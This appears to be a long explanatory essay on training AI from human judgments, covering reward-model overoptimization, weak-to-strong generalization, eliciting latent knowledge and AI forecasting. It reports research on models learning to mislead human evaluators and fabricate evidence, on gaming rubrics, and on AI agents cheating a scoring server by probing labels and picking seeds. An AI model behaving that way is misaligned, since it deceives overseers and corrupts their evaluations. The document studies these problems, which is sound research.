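$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}\approx 57\%$$

The *articulability gap* is the share of what the full model can predict that written criteria do not capture. In academic peer review, written criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Even in mathematics and software, the gap reached 26% and 28% on some tasks. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

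The gap between the articulated model and the full model doesn't seem to come from missing criteria. Automated methods proposed the criteria by looking for what distinguished the preferred texts. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the articulated model's accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, but the researchers estimate that no number of further criteria would raise it above 0.668. Part of the gap may come from the full model using irrelevant clues, such as the time of posting. Correcting for these lowered its accuracy towards 0.73, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

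Two people who read texts where the gap was large found that many were clearly written, were novel or had a twist. These qualities are easy to notice but hard to specify. The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks.

When the articulated and full models picked different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the articulated model. For conference acceptance, it was right 2.1 times as often.

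Spangher and colleagues also write that articulating a preference shifts it away from its tacit part, but they didn't ask anyone to put a preference into words. They had language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added human ones, and ranked them all with the articulated and full models. The full model's favourite was on average at the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's favourite was only at the 60th percentile of the full model's. This fits the idea that selecting by written criteria loses something. But the full model receives the scores on those criteria as input, so its favourites should do fairly well on them. They didn't record which responses people preferred, and they leave an experiment with reinforcement learning to future work.

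They do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, because it contains whatever people's choices have in common beyond the written criteria. That can include shared errors, such as grant reviewers' preference for fashionable topics.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A learner that searches for whatever its judge likes will also find work that the judge overrates. Suppose a reviewer scores a model's drafts perfectly, except for overrating by 30 points those that exaggerate their preliminary results. One draft in 100 does this. These drafts deserve 10 points less than the others on average, so they appear 20 points better. With ten drafts, there is usually no exaggerated one, and the reviewer's pick is on average about 7.5 points better than a normal draft. With 1,000 drafts, about ten are exaggerated, and the reviewer almost always picks one of them. That pick is slightly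 worse than a normal draft chosen at random.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect, known as *overoptimization*, for reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and defined its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, as a developer would train on human choices. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked its gold score.

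The amount of optimisation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-$n$ sampling improves the gold score by 0.90 with 10 answers, by 1.25 with about 1,400, where the curve peaks, and by 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons made the peak higher, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly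 learned anything.

Random error of the kind in the earlier table can't explain the fall, because under that formula a higher score always means higher expected merit. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human labellers. As optimisation against an early reward model increased, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model gave higher scores to the summaries they liked less.

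Developers can therefore stop early, and recent work suggests when. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons can take a learner. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

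$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. More comparisons help only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain did grow roughly with the square root of $\log M$, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. The truth in these experiments was again the score of a large reward model.

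### Answers that mislead their judges

More comparisons make a reward model a better copy of the judges, including their blind spots. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they really want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such a difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference learning with a reward model.)

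In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for this task, one trained on judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

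| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test people thought to write. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, correctness rose and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

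Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models for the story task never saw the stories. The language model saw only the beginning of each, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and may have learned to sound right instead. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found that the original code had also cut off many programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that ordinary training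 produces effects as large as Wen and colleagues found.

The criticism is convincing for tasks where developers can give the learner and the reward model the evidence they need. But on other tasks, nobody has it. Grant reviewers usually can't check an applicant's preliminary results, and a model that writes proposals may not know whether an experiment will work. The flawed story experiment is fairly close to this situation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that missing information made unsupported claims more common. After preference training, a language model claimed that a desirable feature was present in 67.9% of cases where it knew the feature was absent, and in 84.5% where it had no information.

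Some recent work changes what the reward measures. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change people's beliefs. Rewarding them only for the size of the change led to more fabrication and other misconduct. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how they persuaded people could make the models more honest and more persuasive.

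Other researchers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a single number makes it easy for a model to score well for superficial reasons, and that separate criteria leave fewer loopholes. But *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet the literal wording of a rubric while the work as a whole gets worse. It proposes finding and repairing defects in the rubric before training. Another method drops some criteria at random at each step, so that the model does not keep optimising against the same list. A rubric also omits the preferences that nobody managed to write down, which on Spangher and colleagues' figures can be more than a third of what is predictable. So the developer of a grant-writing model has to choose between a score that may be easy to exploit and a list that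 may be incomplete.

### When checking is no easier than producing

One could object that judging isn't generally easier than producing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has many acceptable answers, the producer needs to find only one, while the judge must be able to assess any answer. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that are not rearrangements of each other by giving one of them an extra link. It can be much harder to tell whether two networks that somebody else drew are rearrangements of each other. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) mentions a case from software testing in which language models were better at writing the expected results of tests than at telling which expected results were correct.

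The evidence that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had language models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The models consistently classified a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right, and the paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier. But a model that approved every step would classify as many steps correctly as it had got right, and if most of the steps were wrong, a model that rejected every step would classify even more correctly. So the two percentages don't measure checking and solving on the same scale.

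Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't depend on judging being easier than writing, though. A reviewer whose scores have a correlation of only 0.35 with merit still picks better drafts than the model's typical one, provided the reviewer's errors are unrelated to merit and there are no blind spots that selection can exploit. The more serious problem is that a judge can be accurate on average but inaccurate on the drafts that selection favours. Scores from the reviewer who missed exaggerated results had a correlation of 0.88 with merit across all drafts, higher than the ideal learner's 0.77, yet that reviewer still chose a worse-than-average draft from 1,000. Help with spotting exaggeration would improve that reviewer's choice more than greater accuracy on the other 99% of drafts.

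## Knowledge the learner already has

A language model that scores grant proposals has usually been trained on much of the scientific literature before it is trained on any reviewer's scores. If some of what it learned from the literature bears on merit, then not all its information about the target came through the judgments, and premise 1 of the ceiling argument is false. The model may need the scores only to learn which question to answer.

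### Predicting text can take more than writing it

Cunningham compares asking a model where Venus will be on 16 June with having it complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A model trained to predict text should answer the question as a person would, mistakes included. But what the record says next depends on where Venus actually was. If the model has picked up a regularity in the planet's motion that no astronomer has noticed, it will predict records better by using it. The same model could therefore complete the record correctly even if it answers the question wrongly.

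Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the rest. When the primes are large, factoring their product is far harder than multiplying them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor such products, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in an experiment that the researchers may have been unable to predict.

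*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* applies the argument to the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the planets' positions in the late 1500s but never found the laws they follow. A model that had to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better if it had found those laws, so training would favour whatever in the model came closest to them.

The argument is convincing for records of observations, which are ground truth in the form of text. It is weaker for judgments, because a model that predicts grant scores has to learn about merit only as far as merit affects the scores.

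Even for records, the argument is only about what training rewards. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the lowest possible prediction error is a poor guide to the error a particular system will reach. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* likewise treats whether present models and training methods are good enough as a separate question.

### What a model of planetary orbits learned

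Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then repeated this with thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out the distance between planet and sun. The same search found Newton's law when applied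 to a model that had received the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly.

This doesn't refute the prediction argument, because the model did predict orbits. Kepler could also predict them from their shape, without knowing about gravity. But to answer the judges' question from its own knowledge, a learner needs that knowledge in a form it can apply to a new question, and near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this.

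The outcome depends on assumptions built into the learner. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a few design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the model was given no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead gave a model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. That model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Under Newton's laws, the next position after a short time step depends only on the current and previous ones, so a model without access to earlier positions has to work out the force instead of continuing a curve.

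Cunningham expects some learners to do better than people because they start from better assumptions, or *priors*. The orbit experiments support this, since changing the model's assumptions was enough to change what it learned. The new assumptions are also quite general. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when they had found the right assumptions. Nobody has a formula for the merit of a proposal that could be used to check assumptions in the same way.

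### A question that neither of two people can answer

A learner can also fill gaps between what different people know, which Cunningham calls interpolation. His example is algebraic, but the same reasoning works for farming. One farmer knows that a field yields 10 tonnes with fertiliser and irrigation, and 7 tonnes with irrigation alone. Another knows that it yields 10 tonnes with both and 6 tonnes with fertiliser alone. Neither farmer knows what it yields with neither treatment. A learner that has read both farmers' records can work out that fertiliser adds 3 tonnes and irrigation adds 4, so the untreated field should yield 3 tonnes. This is a numerical version of what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization.

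The learner's answer is right only if the effects of fertiliser and irrigation are additive. If fertiliser works only on irrigated land, the untreated field yields 6 tonnes, and the learner is wrong because of its own assumption that the effects are additive.

It also matters that people write about what they know, as it did with the lawyer and the doctor. If the first farmer had guessed the yield of dry land, the learner might have averaged that guess with the second farmer's measurement.

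### Weak-to-strong generalization

A learner can have the relevant knowledge before it sees any judgments, and use the judgments only to find out which part of that knowledge to apply. Suppose labellers say whether photographs show a dog, and they are right 80% of the time, with random mistakes. The learner has already learned, from other pictures, to sort photographs by whether they contain a dog and by whether they were taken outdoors. If half the photographs with dogs and half of those without were taken outdoors, about 80 of 100 labels will agree with the dog sorting and about 50 with the outdoor sorting. That difference is easily large enough for the learner to identify which sorting to use. If it sorts dogs perfectly, it will then be right every time, even though the labellers were wrong about roughly one photograph in five.

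Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether real models behave like this. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they put a small language model in the place of the human judge. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. The experiment has three steps:

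- Train a small model on true labels, and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
- Train a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
- Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance}-\text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak performance}}$$

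If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 72%, and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A PGR of zero means the large model trained on the small model's labels is no better than the small model. PGR measures the share of the gap recovered, not the gap's size, so a large model that gains one point out of a possible two has a PGR of 50%.

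Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and in nearly every setting the student was more accurate than its supervisor. The gain depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering common-sense questions, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, the PGR was only about 10%.

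The last task most resembles scoring grant proposals, so its low PGR is discouraging. The "true" labels in that task were also human choices, so the PGR measures only agreement with people.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore changed the training to reinforce a student's confident answers even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the change raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, on some tasks and when the two models were close in size.

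Burns and colleagues accept that their results may be too optimistic, because the large models had probably seen similar questions, with answers, in their original training text. In another test, an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised networks that had learned only from unlabelled pictures, so they couldn't have seen the answers before. The PGR was still between about 40% and 60%.

### Why disagreement with the teacher can measure the gain

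Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must do better than its teacher, and by at least the amount that the two disagree. Let $T(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$, $W(x)$ the weak teacher's answer and $S(x)$ the student's. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference:

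$$d(f,g)=E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

The teacher's error is therefore $d(W,T)$, the student's error is $d(S,T)$, and their disagreement is $d(S,W)$. Let $V$ be the set of all functions that the student could learn. The theorem has three conditions:

- $V$ is convex, which means that a weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds if the student's internal representation of the questions stays fixed and training adjusts only the final linear layer.
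- The truth $T$ is in $V$, so the student could learn it from true labels.
- $S$ is the function in $V$ closest to $W$. In other words, the student imitates the teacher as well as it can, with unlimited data.

The conclusion is

$$d(S,T)\le d(W,T)-d(S,W)$$

To prove it, imagine moving the student a small fraction $t$ of the way from $S$ towards the truth. The result, $S+t(T-S)$, is a weighted average of $S$ and $T$, so it is in $V$. It can't be closer to the teacher than $S$ is, because $S$ is the closest function there. Multiplying out its squared distance from $W$ gives

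$$d(S,W)+2t\,E[(S-W)(T-S)]+t^2\,d(S,T)\ \ge\ d(S,W)$$

Cancel $d(S,W)$ and divide by $t$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the last term vanishes, which leaves $E[(S-W)(T-S)]\ge 0$. Now write the teacher's distance from the truth as a path through the student:

$$d(W,T)=d(S,T)+d(S,W)+2E[(S-W)(T-S)]$$

The last term isn't negative, so the teacher's error is at least the sum of the other two, as the theorem states.

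Suppose a reviewer's score is the true merit, plus 3 points times how fashionable the topic is, plus 4 points times how attractive the layout is. Fashion and layout each have mean zero and variance one, and merit, fashion and layout are unrelated to one another. The reviewer's mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student reads the proposals as plain text, so it can represent merit and fashion but not layout. Trained on the reviewer's scores, it learns merit plus 3 points times fashion. Its mean squared error is 3² = 9, which equals the reviewer's error of 25 minus the mean squared difference between the student's and reviewer's scores, 4² = 16.

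The student didn't learn the reviewer's weakness for attractive layouts only because it had no way of expressing it. It could express the weakness for fashionable topics, so it learned that one. If it also had access to the layout, it would copy the reviewer exactly and do no better. The theorem therefore requires a student that can learn the truth but can't learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

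The second condition matters just as much. Suppose part of a proposal's merit lies in its figures, which the plain-text student can't see either, and that this part has a variance of 20. The student's error rises to 29, which is worse than the reviewer's 25. Its disagreement with the reviewer also rises, from 16 to 36, so a large disagreement indicates a gain only if we know that the student could have learned the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have limited data. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the data grow. In their experiments, the gain and the disagreement were nearly equal.

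### When a student corrects errors and when it inherits them

The theorem covers numerical answers and squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, where answers are probabilities. The gain is then at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, but the proof requires the student to train on this divergence with the two distributions in the reverse of the usual order. An ordinary classifier's final layer also fails the convexity condition, so the student has to average many such layers, which adds an error term that vanishes as their number grows. Normal fine-tuning does neither of these things, so the result doesn't show that the students of Burns and colleagues were certain to gain.

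A student can become more accurate than its teacher even when it has no advantage in size or representation. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model and train by the same rule. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's answers to new questions. The student learns too little about the target if it gets too few answers, and reproduces the teacher's errors if it gets too many. With a number in between, it can be more accurate than the teacher, because it has enough data to learn the main pattern but not the finer detail, where more of the teacher's error lies.

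Extra labels from one consistent teacher don't cancel errors the way extra reviews from different people do, and they can eventually do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which additional labels from a teacher eventually removed the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues likewise found that their students began to fit the supervisor's mistakes before finishing one pass through the data.

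When a student could learn from any of several supervisors, the most accurate one isn't always the best choice, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. A reviewer who strongly favors attractive layouts may be an excellent teacher for a student that reads only plain text. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students and squared error, a supervisor's usefulness depends on the errors that remain after the student has filtered them. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

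They also prove that unlabelled data can't show which supervisor to use. In another of their examples, two supervisors each give the same answers in two imaginary worlds, but the truth in one world is the reverse of the truth in the other. Training on the first supervisor's answers raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Nothing the student or the supervisors do reveals which world they are in, so choosing the right supervisor requires some true labels. The number needed depends mostly on how many supervisors there are and how noisy the labels are, not on the size of the student. A funder that knew how a modest number of past projects had turned out might therefore be able to choose between a few panels.

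A few true labels can also help predict when a teacher is likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use a teacher's internal activity to predict whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, then used it to select the teacher's most trustworthy labels on other sets. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the selected labels did about as well as students trained on true labels in five of eight settings, and better in one.

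Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this "near-lossless", but they measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, not from the teacher's. In their largest example, the teacher was right 52.6% of the time. The student was right 79.4% of the time before training, 87.1% after training on the selected labels and 87.0% after training on true ones. The formula of Burns and colleagues would already give the untrained student a PGR of 78%. Training on the selected labels did about as well as training on true ones, but the method worked poorly when the new task had a different format from the one with known answers. To use it for grant proposals, somebody would first need a similar kind of judgment with known answers.

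### Methods that AI agents found

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

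One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and combines this, by Bayes' rule, with the student's own opinion before training. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the student initially gives answer B a 90% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

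$$\frac{0.7\times 0.1}{0.7\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.9}\approx 21\%$$

so the label changes to B. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then estimates the teacher's error rates again using the improved student.

The agents' ideas carried over to other tasks with mixed success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise.

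They think the production trial failed because the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. If the teacher picks A and the student gives B only a 55% chance of being better, the formula still gives A a 66% chance, so the teacher's label stands. They tried only a forced choice between A and B, and suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would have helped.

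The agents couldn't see the true labels, but the winning method was still chosen using them. An agent could submit its student's predictions to a server as often as it liked, and the server returned the PGR, calculated from the true labels. Some agents cheated by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct answer. Others cheated by training with many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but honest agents also used the scores to decide which ideas to keep.

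The experiment therefore shows that methods exist for getting nearly all of a student's ability out of a weak teacher's labels, but not how to choose one where nobody has true labels. A funder could develop a method on mathematics, for example, and hope it also works on proposals. The result for mathematics makes this reasonable to try, but the second-best method looked good on two tasks and did harm on the third, which nobody would have noticed without true labels.

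### Training without a teacher

If the strong model already has the knowledge, it may not need the weak teacher's labels. *Unsupervised elicitation* trains a model on its own labels. A method that Jiaxin Wen and others published in 2025 searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label well from the others. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned should be easier to predict in this way than arbitrary ones.

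The Anthropic researchers tuned four methods by hand, including a version of unsupervised elicitation, and none had a PGR above 0.23 on the chatbot task. The agents did much better with a method that also relies on consistency but makes some use of the teacher's labels. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that reverses when the two chatbot answers swap places, as a judgment of which is better should. The pattern divides the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is better, so the method uses the ranking that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It also gives more weight to labels on which the teacher and the pattern agree. Combined with further training for consistency, this method reached a PGR of 0.93.

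A poor teacher is enough to choose between a pattern and its opposite. But consistency is a weak requirement, because it doesn't distinguish between equally coherent concepts. A model that has read thousands of grant reviews may have learned both which proposals are good and which ones reviewers like. Labels based on either concept would be consistent, and where the two differ, the teacher's labels favour the second.

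### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2022 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked how to get a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check its answers. Suppose a learner has worked out from the scientific literature that a proposal's preliminary results can't be right, although the reviewers believed them. If we ask whether the results are sound, one kind of learner reports what it has worked out, and another predicts what the reviewers would say.

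| The results are | Reviewers believe they are | Learner that reports | Learner that predicts the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | "sound" | "sound" |
| wrong | wrong | "wrong" | "wrong" |
| wrong | sound | "wrong" | "sound" |

If the training data contain only proposals of the first two kinds, both learners fit them perfectly. If the data also contain the third kind, labelled with the reviewers' answers, the learner that predicts the reviewers fits better. Only someone who knew which proposals were of the third kind could remove them, and even then training would not favour the learner that reports. The dog photographs have the same problem if the labellers' mistakes aren't random. If a learner can also sort photographs by whether they *look* to people as if they show a dog, this third way of sorting will match the labels best.

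Burns and colleagues think their experiments may understate this danger. Their large models had never trained to predict what small models say, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text. Yudkowsky argues that a model that predicts this text well has to predict human mistakes too. This skill would make imitating the judge an easy solution for a model supervised by people.

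The model may still contain the knowledge. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to a model's internal activity to see how well it could predict the correct answers. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the model was trained on a weak supervisor's labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on true labels. But they needed true labels to fit the classifier, so the method doesn't help someone who has none.

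Cunningham's second prompt avoids the problem for Venus because astronomers recorded where they saw the planet, and a model can learn to continue those records instead of answering as an astronomer would. An equivalent prompt for a grant proposal might begin "Ten years later, the project was found to have". Texts like this exist for funded projects but not for most rejected proposals, so a model completing the sentence for a rejected proposal usually has to extrapolate from the funded ones or rely on what people would expect.

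## Outcomes that arrive after the judgment

When reviewers score a proposal, they have no ground truth to check their scores against. Some years after a funder pays for the project, anyone can compare what it achieved with what the reviewers expected. A learner trained on such results gets information about the target that didn't come through the judges, so premise 1 of the ceiling argument no longer holds.

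From the 1980s on, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and the economy and waited to see which came true, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of people who were good at forecasting and called them *superforecasters*.

Developers can often avoid the wait by using questions that events have already settled. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a method called Future-as-Label, which gives a model only the evidence from before a certain date and trains it on what happened afterwards. This works only if the model doesn't already know the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that settled questions may appear in the text the model first trained on.

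### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecast is usually a probability, and a single event can't show that "70%" was right or wrong. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is *strictly proper* if they expect any other report to score worse. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

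Suppose a forecaster believes that a drug trial has a 70% chance of success. The expected Brier score for reporting $q$ is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

The honest report has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the rule used the plain difference instead of its square, the expected score would be $0.7(1-q)+0.3q=0.7-0.4q$, which improves as $q$ rises. The forecaster would then do best by reporting 100%, and a model trained on this rule would learn to be overconfident.

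*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on settled questions, proves that with a strictly proper score, the policy that earns the most reward is also the best at forecasting, provided no information about the outcomes leaks into the evidence. In practice, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but that models trained for too long may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. This is presumably because each question has only one recorded outcome, so a model that sees the question often enough can learn the outcome instead of its probability.

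All proper rules favour the same honest report, but the choice among them can still matter. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 1% and the event happens. If the model had said 0.1%, its Brier score would have been only slightly worse, 0.998 instead of 0.980. The logarithmic rule's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it would have risen from 4.6 to 6.9. With limited data, the two rules therefore train a model differently.

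### Markets that pay for corrections

A prediction market pools many people's forecasts and gives each of them a reason to correct the others. In the usual design, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. If the price is 40 cents, anyone who thinks the event has a 55% chance expects to make 15 cents on each contract. Their buying raises the price until the remaining traders no longer think it is too low. Unlike in a majority vote, a few well-informed people can outweigh a mistaken majority by betting more. People who are usually wrong lose money, which leaves them less able to move the price.

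The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market that applies a scoring rule directly. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the improvement in its score. With the Brier score, moving a forecast from 40% to 55% earns 0.36 − 0.2025 = 0.1575 if the event happens and loses 0.3025 − 0.16 = 0.1425 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is 55% expects to gain 0.0225. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

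Market prices and similar pooled forecasts are fairly accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

The best human forecasters may still do better than a market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that they had a better Brier score than the market Polymarket on 16 races, 0.086 compared with 0.101. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would be ahead whoever won it. Sixteen races in one election are weak evidence, though. The superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats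 won all three, so a single national swing could explain much of the advantage.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and half concern statistical series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, built by the company Cassi AI, the difference had a p-value of 0.41. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

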